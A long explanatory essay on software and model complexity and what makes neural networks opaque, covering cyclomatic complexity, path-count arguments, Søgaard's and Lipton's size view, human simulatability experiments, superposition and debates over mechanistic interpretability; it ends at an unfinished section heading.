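The architect Robert Venturi considered complexity a merit. His *Complexity and Contradiction in Architecture* (1966) objects to the bareness of modern buildings and praises elements that do two jobs or allow two readings, such as a wall that also serves as a screen. Visitors may disagree about what such a building means, but they can see everything that makes it complex, whereas an engineer may be unable to say why a neural network gave an answer.

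### Programs and accidents

Thomas McCabe's *A Complexity Measure* (1976) gave software engineers a way to express a program's complexity as a number. The programmer draws the program as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move to another step. If the graph is in one piece and has E arrows and N nodes, the program's cyclomatic complexity is E − N + 2. For ordinary code, this equals the number of two-way decisions plus one.

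A program might have ten if-statements in a row, each of which runs an extra step if its condition is true. Its graph has ten decisions, ten extra steps and an exit, or 21 nodes. Each if-statement has three arrows: one into the extra step, one past it, and one from the extra step onwards. The cyclomatic complexity is therefore 30 − 21 + 2 = 11. But if the conditions are independent, each if-statement doubles the number of paths through the program, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths.

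McCabe's number counts independent paths. In the example, these could be the path that skips every extra step and the ten paths that take exactly one. Adding and subtracting the arrows of these 11 paths gives the arrows of all the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described a way of testing software based on independent paths (NIST, 1996), in which the amount of testing rises with the cyclomatic number. Testing these 11 paths would try every branch of the example but miss a fault that occurs only when two particular conditions are both true, for instance if one extra step sets a number to zero and a later one divides by it.

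Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) separates a program's essential complexity, which belongs to the task, from its accidental complexity, which comes from how people build the solution. A payroll program has to follow the tax rules however well someone writes it, so the complexity of those rules is essential. If the program also converts dates between three formats because three teams never agreed on one, that complexity is accidental.

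Brooks argued that no new tool would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing all the accidental difficulty would do this only if it took up at least nine-tenths of their work, and he thought earlier inventions had already removed most of it. His distinction between accidental and essential difficulty separates opacity that rewriting a system could remove from opacity that would remain. But which difficulties are essential depends on what counts as the task. An odd exception in the tax rules is essential for a programmer who has to implement it, but accidental for a legislator, who could repeal it.

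In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of industrial plants and aircraft, the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system interactively complex if failures can combine in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for correction. Perrow expected serious accidents where both conditions hold, as in nuclear power stations. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, so unexpected interactions rarely turn into disasters.

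At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument suggested there was too much water. The data they had misled them about the state of the plant.

Perrow's definition is partly circular because it includes the operators' failure to understand. But he also lists physical causes, such as a component that serves two subsystems, and indirect instruments like the valve light. An investigator can look for these without first asking whether anyone was confused.

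Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies safety, divides complexity further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011):

- Interactive complexity concerns the interactions among components.
- Dynamic complexity concerns changes over time.
- Decompositional complexity arises when a division of the system into physical parts doesn't match a division into functions.
- Nonlinear complexity arises when the connection between cause and effect is not direct or obvious.

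Decompositional complexity is close to what Wimsatt saw in the fruit fly. Leveson stresses that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs shook as they unfolded, and the software treated the sensor signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. The sensors and the software each worked as intended, so engineers who tested them separately would have found nothing wrong.

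### From counting paths to opacity

In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) base an argument about scientific software on the number of all possible paths through a program (1,024 in the if-statement example), not just the independent ones (11). They estimate that real programs have about one two-way branch for every ten lines, so a program of M lines has about 2^(M/10) paths. A short program of 1,000 lines has about 10³⁰ paths, and many scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

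Symons and Horner say that in science without software, researchers can estimate how errors are distributed by checking a random sample, often of about a hundred cases. They argue that this method is unreliable for software because software branches, so the only general alternative is to test every path. At one path per second, testing the 1,000-line program would take 10³⁰ seconds, ten trillion times the figure they use for the lifetime of the universe. They put the practical limit for such testing at about 300 lines and conclude that the distribution of errors in larger programs is unknowable.

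*Can we trust Big Data?* (Symons and Alvarado 2016) connects software error to Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. The two are related because an unknown error on an untested path through a program affects whether the program's result is justified.

But a program can have a vast number of paths and still be easy to understand. A program that goes through a list of 100 coin tosses and adds one to a total for each heads has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, one for the loop, one for the if-statement and one more. Since each toss can go either way, the program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, about 10³⁰, as many as the 1,000-line program. (Bang, Aydin and Bultan's *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs* counts only paths up to a chosen length, because a loop with no fixed end would give infinitely many.) Nobody needs to test all 2¹⁰⁰ paths, because a reader can see that the program handles each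 toss correctly and that no toss affects how it treats the next.

Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500, because he can check the dials one at a time even though the number of combinations is the same. Similarly, a program is easier to understand when programmers can check its parts one at a time.

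Programmers can sometimes prove that all the paths are correct without running any of them. Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. By Symons and Horner's estimate, it would have about 10²⁶² paths. The proof covered every path, though it took years of expert work and assumed that the hardware and certain other components worked correctly.

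The philosopher Nicola Angius pointed out that some automatic tools find errors without running the program, and that others check a simplified model of it. Symons and Horner agreed that these methods work and that programmers use them too little. But they replied that tools which only read the code miss errors that depend on values known only when the program runs, and that checking a model is not the same as checking the software itself. They also stressed that their claim was about software in general. The seL4 proof does not refute that claim if it means that no single method works for every program, but the claim does not imply that the errors in any particular large program are unknowable.

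Random sampling is also more useful than the argument implies. If testers draw 3,000 inputs at random from those that users will supply and the program handles all of them correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such inputs, however many paths it has. They still don't know where the remaining errors are, and the estimate no longer holds if users start to supply different inputs. Horner and Symons themselves later reported that four decades of studies had found broadly similar average error rates in software, so researchers know something about how errors are distributed.

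Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* that the shortcomings of scientific simulations come from modellers who fail to adopt sound software engineering, not from the nature of simulation or of the human mind. In Brooks's terms, much of the opacity would be accidental. This reply to the path-count argument is strongest where a program could have been divided into parts that people can check separately. It is weaker where the thing being modelled, such as the climate, has parts that strongly affect each other, because a program that kept them apart would be wrong.

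Not knowing whether a program contains errors is also different from not knowing why it gave a certain output. Each run takes only one path. A programmer with a record of the run can follow the 100 or so branches that a 1,000-line program took and may be able to explain the result completely, while knowing nothing about the other 10³⁰ paths. The path count is a reason to doubt that a program is reliable, but it does not by itself make the program's outputs inexplicable.

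### The software around a model

A working AI system contains much more than a trained model. Other programs collect the data, convert it, fill in missing values, pass it to the model and act on the answer. Engineers at Google described the resulting problems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015). "Technical debt" is the extra work that programmers' shortcuts create later. The engineers suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5 per cent machine learning code, with the rest connecting it to other software.

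Sculley and colleagues described several ways machine learning systems become hard to follow. Teams add data sources one after another until data preparation becomes a "pipeline jungle". Another team may start using a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. A model may also influence its own future training data. Because a model combines its inputs, changing one can alter the weight that training gives to all the others, which they called the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE) principle.

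They also warned that old experiments left in the code as extra branches produce an exponential increase in cyclomatic complexity. By McCabe's definition this is a mistake, and it shows that even specialists confuse two measures that are both called complexity. Ten more if-statements add only ten to the cyclomatic number but multiply the number of paths by 1,024.

The surrounding software can make a system opaque even if its model is simple. A bank might score loan applicants with a three-term formula that anyone can read. One term is income, and an upstream program replaces missing incomes with last year's regional average. If an applicant gets a low score, a clerk can use the formula to show exactly how the score was calculated, but not why the calculation used an income the applicant never reported. To explain that, someone has to trace the data through programs that several teams may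 own.

AI agents add another layer of complexity because a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion. A log can show which sequence occurred, as it can for ordinary software. In ordinary code, an if-statement gives the condition for taking each branch, but an agent's choices come from a trained model, so the reason for a step may be unclear even with a log.

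When several agents work together, some failures come from how they are arranged. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into 14 types. Some concern the system's design or how it checks the finished work. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds information another needs. An investigator who examined only the language model would miss these.

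AI-written code raises a different problem, because people may use it without ever understanding it. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a style of programming in which a person tells a model what to build, accepts its changes without reading them and pastes any error messages back in. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for the others.

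In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers know things about a program that its text and documents do not fully record, such as why they chose one design over another and how to change the program safely. When the last of them leaves, their successors have to rebuild that knowledge, and Naur doubted that they could do so from the documents alone. With vibe-coded software, there may never have been a person who had this knowledge.

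This ignorance can come from neglect rather than complexity. A model may write 50 plain lines that any programmer could explain after ten minutes of reading, but that nobody has read. Neglect is no longer a sufficient explanation when a team receives code faster than its members can read it, or when the code's parts are so interconnected that reading one file reveals little about what the program will do.

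## The view that opacity comes from size

In everyday use, "complex" often means having too many parts to keep in mind. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Even if the true limit were ten times higher, a million-parameter network would exceed it more than ten thousand times over. Size would explain why publishing a network's weights doesn't make it understandable, and why experts struggle as well as beginners. It also fits the history, since conventional spam filters and customer risk models, as Søgaard notes, had hundreds or thousands of parameters, whereas language models have billions.

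Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, turns this idea into a test. A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, this means the person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the cut-off could vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has trillions of parameters, would fail at any cut-off in that range.

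On this view, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He is responding to the many researchers who call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable.

Lipton also points out that simulatability could depend on the size of the whole model or on the amount of calculation behind one prediction. In a decision tree, the two can be very different. A balanced tree with a million endpoints needs only about 20 yes-or-no questions per prediction, because each answer rules out half of the remaining endpoints. A person could explain any one prediction by reading out the 20 answers, but could not survey the whole tree.

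### Søgaard's test

Søgaard examines five properties of neural networks that writers have blamed for their opacity:

- size, meaning a very large number of parameters
- continuity, meaning that networks calculate with smoothly varying numbers instead of separate symbols
- nonlinearity
- instrumentality, meaning that parameters in the hidden layers have no defined meaning
- incrementality, meaning that training uses small batches of examples in a particular order

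To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard starts with a model that people already understand, adds that one property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing the property from an opaque network would not show whether it causes opacity, because another property might be enough to keep the network opaque.

He starts with small decision trees and with naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that "superb" appears in 8 per cent of positive film reviews and 1 per cent of negative ones. If a new review contains "superb", the classifier multiplies the odds that the review is positive by 8. If "dull" appears in 2 per cent of positive reviews and 6 per cent of negative ones, the classifier divides the odds by 3 when it finds that word. If the odds start even and all other words are ignored,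 a review with both words has odds of 8 to 3, or a 73 per cent chance of being positive. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other.

| Property | Søgaard's evidence | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nobody can follow a tree with millions of branches, but each number in it is still a simple statistic | Yes | No |
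| Continuity | Naive Bayes calculates with probabilities, and people understand small versions | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and people understand them | No | No |
| Instrumentality | A tree stays readable if it uses a combined quantity, such as mass calculated from volume and density | No | No |
| Incrementality | The order of the examples can affect even a network with two parameters | No | Yes, unless training always reaches the same result |

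His example of a readable nonlinear model is a decision tree that labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". No weighted sum of colour and shape can separate the two groups, but the rule is easy to follow.

A thought experiment shows why the history of training does not affect inference-opacity. Suppose network A reaches its weights through training, while network B gets the same weights by chance when a computer sets its starting values at random. The two networks are identical, so their outputs must be equally hard to explain, even though B was never trained.

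Training history does matter to someone who asks where the weights came from. Millions of examples may have shifted each parameter, and a different order could have produced different values. Some writers explain this by treating training as a dynamical system. Naive Bayes doesn't have this problem, because a count of how many reviews contain "superb" is the same in any order. Søgaard also mentions ID5R, a method that builds a decision tree one example at a time but ends with the same tree whatever the order. Step-by-step training therefore causes opacity only when the order of the examples can change the result.

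The conclusion about size is less certain. Søgaard considers the objection that a person could check a huge naive Bayes model one word at a time and pick out the words that mattered. He replies that this works only if few words matter. In a 50-word review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones, and in a 100-word review, eight might outweigh four. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter eventually becomes too long to remember.

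But this example lengthens the review without enlarging the model. A naive Bayes classifier with a vocabulary of 500,000 words stores a million word frequencies, two for each word, but classifying a 50-word review uses at most 100 of them. So the example shows that long calculations are hard to follow, which is the other half of Lipton's distinction. Søgaard could reply that his definition concerns why a model gives its outputs "in general", and nobody can survey a million frequencies. In that case, a model could count as opaque even though a person could explain how it classified any short review.

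Søgaard reports finding no model in the literature that was both small and inference-opaque. He proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis": "No small models are inference-opaque." AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, directly challenges this hypothesis.

### Large linear models and neural networks

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that size can overwhelm people but thinks that neural networks are opaque in a different way. He distinguishes three kinds of access that an expert may have to a system:

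- A system is tractable if its calculations are explicit and a computer can carry them out. All technical systems are tractable.
- It is intelligible if an expert can inspect it piece by piece. Zerilli's examples include large linear models, long lists of rules and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees.
- It is fathomable if a person can contemplate it all at once, as with a simple linear regression. This is Lipton's simulatability under another name.

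Zerilli holds that neural networks are only tractable. The obstacles to understanding a large linear model are practical, such as limited memory. In a neural network, so many inputs interact that people cannot disentangle their effects. He compares this with the psychologist David Marr's idea of a process whose interaction is "its own simplest description".

The difference matters to someone with a narrow question. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a linear formula of 10,000 terms. Nobody can keep the whole formula in mind, but if an applicant asks how much one late payment lowered her score, a clerk can read the answer from a single coefficient. If the bank instead used a neural network that was also too large to simulate, the effect of the late payment might depend on everything else in her application.

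Søgaard objects that linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible. He imagines a small naive Bayes classifier with an extra rule that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, so on Søgaard's reading, Zerilli would have to call the model unintelligible, although anyone can understand it.

Zerilli does not treat every nonlinear model as unintelligible, though the preceding argument is a good one against doing so. He says that a model remains intelligible as long as it is linear, which leaves room for other intelligible models, and his list of intelligible models includes random forests and boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear. But he gives no rule for deciding which nonlinear models belong on the list, and this is the weakness in his account.

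Søgaard's other objection is that a program can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree. If experts can inspect trees but not networks, he argues, only the size of the trees can explain the difference. But the tree can be much larger than the network. With a common type of activation function, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, so 100 hidden units can combine in up to 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and the tree could need a branch for each. That tree would be far too large to read, as Søgaard says, but the network might have only a few thousand parameters.

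### Replacing a model with a smaller one

If size makes a model opaque, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves in nearly the same way. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. He calls this the trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness, or roughly between brevity and accuracy, and expresses it as a quantity to minimise:

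Σ ℓ(aᵢ, oᵢ) + λk

Here oᵢ is the original model's output for example i, aᵢ is the smaller model's output, and ℓ is a penalty for any difference between them. k is the number of nonzero parameters in the smaller model, and λ sets the weight on keeping k small.

Suppose one summary has 10 parameters and disagrees with the original on 100 test cases, while another has 60 parameters and disagrees on 20. If each disagreement adds a 1-point penalty and λ is 1, their scores are 110 and 80, so the longer summary is better. If λ is 2, the scores are 120 and 140, so the shorter one is better. The formula doesn't determine λ, because the right value depends on who needs the explanation and how much error they can accept.

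Søgaard notes that researchers have removed 95% of the parameters from some networks with only a small loss of performance. But a network that starts with a million parameters would still have 50,000, far too many to keep in mind. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, give a person much less to keep in mind, but Søgaard cites research suggesting that existing saliency methods are unreliable.

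Smaller models do better when a short formula already fits the task. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested pruning terms from formulas for financial decisions, such as detecting fraud. Across four datasets, pruning lowered a standard 0-to-1 score for finding rare cases by at most 0.008. These models were equations that people could write down even before pruning, so the result doesn't show that a large network has an equally short and accurate substitute.

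Counting parameters also leaves out how hard each one is to use. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) uses a size measure for models made of rules, but acknowledges that it mainly captures the memory needed to store a model, not the mental effort of simulating it. For example, "income plus twice savings is above 50,000" has only one more number than "income is above 50,000", but checking it also requires a multiplication and an addition.

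### Experiments with people

Several earlier experiments measured how well people can follow models or explanations of different sizes. All of them used examples that are tiny by today's standards.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people worksheets for three models: a decision tree, a neural network with only three hidden units, and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Participants first calculated a model's yes-or-no output for a given input, then said what the output would be if one input changed slightly, without space to redo the whole calculation. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

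| Model | Correct original output | Correct output after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on either question, and the result for networks after a change was not reliably better. Yet these networks had at most five inputs and a few dozen parameters. The results don't refute Søgaard's hypothesis, because his definition concerns experts and the participants were members of the public, but they show that even a few dozen parameters can be too many for most people to follow.

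Slack and colleagues counted the operations needed for each prediction, not the parameters in each model. One of their decision trees takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, although its size stays the same. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. Their accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment cannot show whether people found the networks harder because the calculations were longer or of a different kind.

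Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested length separately from other sources of difficulty. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the sets, the number of new concepts introduced and how often the same terms were repeated. Across six experiments they recruited 900 people, of whom 367 met the conditions for inclusion.

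Each extra line added about one second to the time people took, while each new concept added about six. Repeating terms had no significant effect on time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. In the experiments on length, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed input would alter the result than to work out a result from the rules. Extending the rules from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

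People can remember more when items are grouped. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, so Lage and colleagues expected naming a recurring combination of conditions to help. Instead, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a named concept had its own line than when the same conditions appeared within longer rules. Looking up the definitions may have slowed them down.

Even a model with eight inputs can be too large for people to follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people used a linear model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some people saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Some could see the coefficients and others could not, but the model's predictions were the same for everyone.

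People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even people who saw none. Seeing the coefficients also made people less likely to correct an obvious mistake, in which the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment because it had three bathrooms. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The eight-input model should be easy to fathom in Zerilli's terms, but it was already too much for people making a quick estimate.

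According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers now often use "simulatability" for how well someone can predict a model's outputs from an explanation of it. Some researchers have language models make the predictions instead of human participants, because experiments with people are difficult to scale up. But these simulators "can bypass explanations", according to the paper's subtitle. Even when they do use an explanation, their success provides little evidence about human memory, which is the subject of the size view.

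### Models of the same size

Size alone does not determine how hard something looks to understand, because the arrangement of its parts also matters. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack the same items into the same bins and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred solutions that were close to a simple packing rule, had simpler contents in each bin and appeared in a more orderly layout. The study measured how easy the solutions seemed, not whether people could use them, and the solutions were not trained models.

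Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains why size is an incomplete measure for trained models. He finds that linear models and small decision trees are both easy to grasp, but that people understand them in different ways. In a linear model of rents, an extra square metre of floor space adds the same amount to the rent of every flat, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In a tree, someone who knows the rule for small flats in the city centre may know nothing about the rule for large flats in the suburbs. They have to start with the whole tree and see how it divides up the cases.

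Räz also discusses two types of model that extend these ideas. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input. A person can plot and study the curves one at a time, however much they bend, but the model leaves out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) can include interactions by multiplying segments together, but the segments must be straight. Räz describes the choice between the two as a trade-off, and gives it as one reason why it is hard to put all models on a single scale of interpretability.

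From these cases Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of a single input can be, and how many inputs interact and how complicated their interactions are. Neural networks do badly on all four. Räz agrees with Søgaard that larger models of any type are generally harder to grasp, but the last two dimensions can change while size stays the same. Interactions also don't always make a model hard to understand. A small decision tree can combine many inputs and still be readable, because it combines them through a simple sequence of yes-or-no questions.

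Recent work on rule-based models also suggests that the way parts combine matters. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that build a model from short rules. People can read each rule, but several may apply to the same case, some raising the score and others lowering it. The paper argues that how hard it is to trace a prediction depends on how many rules apply at once, but it only measured the overlaps and did not test this on people. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, who performed better with models that add up effects within each region of the data than with models that include interactions between pairs of inputs. However, everyone saw the additive models first and had a practice round with one, which may account for some of the difference.

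### Whether interaction matters only in large numbers

Søgaard anticipates the objection that neural networks are opaque because they have several of the five properties at once. His test cannot rule this out. Adding nonlinearity to a small model shows that nonlinearity alone does not make it opaque, but does not show whether a large nonlinear model is harder to understand than a large linear one.

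He replies that some networks lack some of the five properties, and that other methods share the ones networks do have. Online random forests, for example, can be large, instrumental and incremental, yet researchers usually consider them inference-transparent. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, which implies that a large forest is opaque, whatever researchers usually think. Small forests are easier to understand, but they don't show what happens when size and interaction occur together.

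Søgaard also argues that interactions cause opacity only when there are many of them. He grants that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers, but says that in both cases only the number of items is enough to cause opacity.

The view that opacity comes from size works for models that store each interaction separately. Suppose ten switches control the brightness of a lamp. If each switch adds a fixed amount, ten numbers describe the system. If the effect of each switch depends on all the others, each of the 1,024 settings may give a different brightness, and the description may need 1,024 numbers. The interactions make the model larger, so Søgaard can say that its size makes it opaque.

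But a model can also produce complicated interactions by using a few parameters many times. The logistic map repeats one short rule and has no parameters to train, yet nobody can say why two nearby starting values end up far apart without doing the calculation. A recurrent neural network also applies the same weights at every step. If "small" means having few parameters, such models may be counterexamples to Søgaard's hypothesis. He could avoid them by measuring size in computations, as he does at the end of his article.

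A large number of computations is not enough to make a system opaque either. The program that counts heads stays easy to understand however many coin tosses it processes. A linear model with a million equal weights is just as easy to understand, since it adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by one number. Søgaard could answer that this model needs only one parameter, but he would then be measuring the length of the model's shortest description, not its number of parameters.

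## The view that opacity comes from interaction and feedback

Scientists who study weather, ecosystems and brains explain opacity more by how a system's parts interact than by its size. In a complex system, what each part does depends on what the others are doing, so someone who studies the parts separately will miss much of what matters. If neural networks are complex systems in this sense, even a fairly small one could be opaque. Some writers make this argument about the trained network, others about the process of training.

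### Explaining a network from its units

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott apply the argument to trained networks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the parts and interactions that produce its behaviour. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by measuring every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are the same kind of system, with a huge number of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. They therefore argue that researchers should start from patterns across many units rather than from single units or small circuits.

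The comparison with weather supports only part of this. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because averages such as temperature and pressure give them nearly all the information they need for a forecast. A trained network is closer to Weaver's organised complexity, where averages are not enough. Starting at a higher level helps only if somebody finds quantities at that level that are as useful for predicting a network's behaviour as temperature and pressure are for predicting the weather.

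Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into a paragraph. That argument is about length and would apply equally to a table of random numbers, whose entries don't interact.

More direct evidence is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. But if every layer depended heavily on every other, removing one should ruin the model. The result fits just as well with layers that each make a small and fairly independent contribution, or with layers that can substitute for one another. In the second case, removing layers is a poor way to find out what they do, because an investigator could remove an important layer and see no change.

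### Superposition

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that finding out what each unit responds to often fails to explain a network, because one unit responds to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as whiskers in a photograph. A common explanation for why units respond to several features is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. It can do this if it represents each feature with a pattern of activity across several units instead of a single unit.

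For example, two units can represent three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Leaves | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These patterns are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, on a graph with one axis for each unit. To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If the photograph contains only whiskers, the tests give 1 for whiskers and −0.5 for each of the other two features. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the two false readings.

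The arrangement works worse when features occur together. If the photograph contains both whiskers and wheels, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature registers at half strength. If all three features are present, the patterns cancel out and the network detects nothing. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely appear in the same input. It also works better in large networks, because with hundreds of units, there can be far more patterns that barely overlap than there are units.

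Superposition explains why one unit can be hard to interpret on its own. In the example, a reading of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean wheels or leaves, and only checking unit 2 can settle which. The network can still have separate parts, because anyone who knows the three patterns can identify the features. The boundaries between features cross the boundaries between units, which is what Wimsatt called descriptive complexity. Interaction causes trouble only when features occur together, because the reading for whiskers then depends on whether wheels are also present. If features rarely occur together, they are nearly decomposable even though the units are not.

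Nobody knows the patterns in advance, so researchers look for them by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the units' activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority, after its sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed.

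Hendrycks and Hiscott offer two possible reasons for such results. Some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or the network may not use concepts that people would recognise. Only the first reason concerns how the parts are arranged, and a better method might overcome it. A poor score on a detection task can't show which reason is right, or whether the sparse autoencoder was a poor tool.

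### Studying a network like an organism

A year earlier, Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) had used the comparison with living things to reach the opposite conclusion. Biologists explain organisms by assigning simpler operations to parts, as Bechtel and Richardson described, and then interfering with the parts to check the results. Kästner and Crook recommend the same strategies for large neural networks. For them, a part can be any structure that does a particular job, including a pattern spread across many units, and need not be a single unit or layer.

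Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues generated pictures that made each unit respond as strongly as possible, and sorted the units in the early layers into families by what the pictures looked like. One family seemed to respond to curves. The researchers traced its connections back towards the input and found that units sensitive to small striped patches feed units that respond to lines, which feed the curve detectors.

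The researchers then considered whether these units might really be detecting particular curved objects. They showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the units still responded. Finally, one of the researchers built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, following the design they thought they had found. The copy responded to images much as the original did.

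The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, far more than anyone can keep in mind, yet a few sentences can describe how it works. That counts against both the view that size alone makes a network opaque and the view that interaction does. However, the explanation covers only one job in the early layers of an image classifier, and people already had the concept of a curve. It is much less clear what the parts would be in a language model that writes legal advice.

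Attempts on language models have gone less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but the group did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Other parts of the model must also have been involved. In a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, a unit seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another set of texts it responded most strongly to something else.

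Kästner and Crook reply to this sort of worry that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts to decompose a network can show how decomposable it is. This is reasonable, but it makes their position hard to refute, since any failure might mean the researchers had looked for the wrong parts. They would need to say how many failures, and of what kind, should lead researchers to give up.

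They are more persuasive about why a network should be easier to explain than a brain, even if biologists still don't understand brains. Researchers know every connection weight in a network and can perform any experiment on it exactly. They can also design networks that are easier to study. Even a partial explanation can be useful. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label saying "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary tests had not led anyone to expect this. Inside the model, researchers found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict others like it.

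Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Kästner and Crook less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity that correspond to high-level properties, such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Kästner and Crook count this as a form of mechanistic interpretability. Both pairs therefore accept that researchers can explain some behaviour by patterns inside a network. They disagree about whether researchers can build up from small circuits to an account of the whole network, and the evidence from InceptionV1 and Chinchilla is too limited to settle that.

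### Training as a dynamical system

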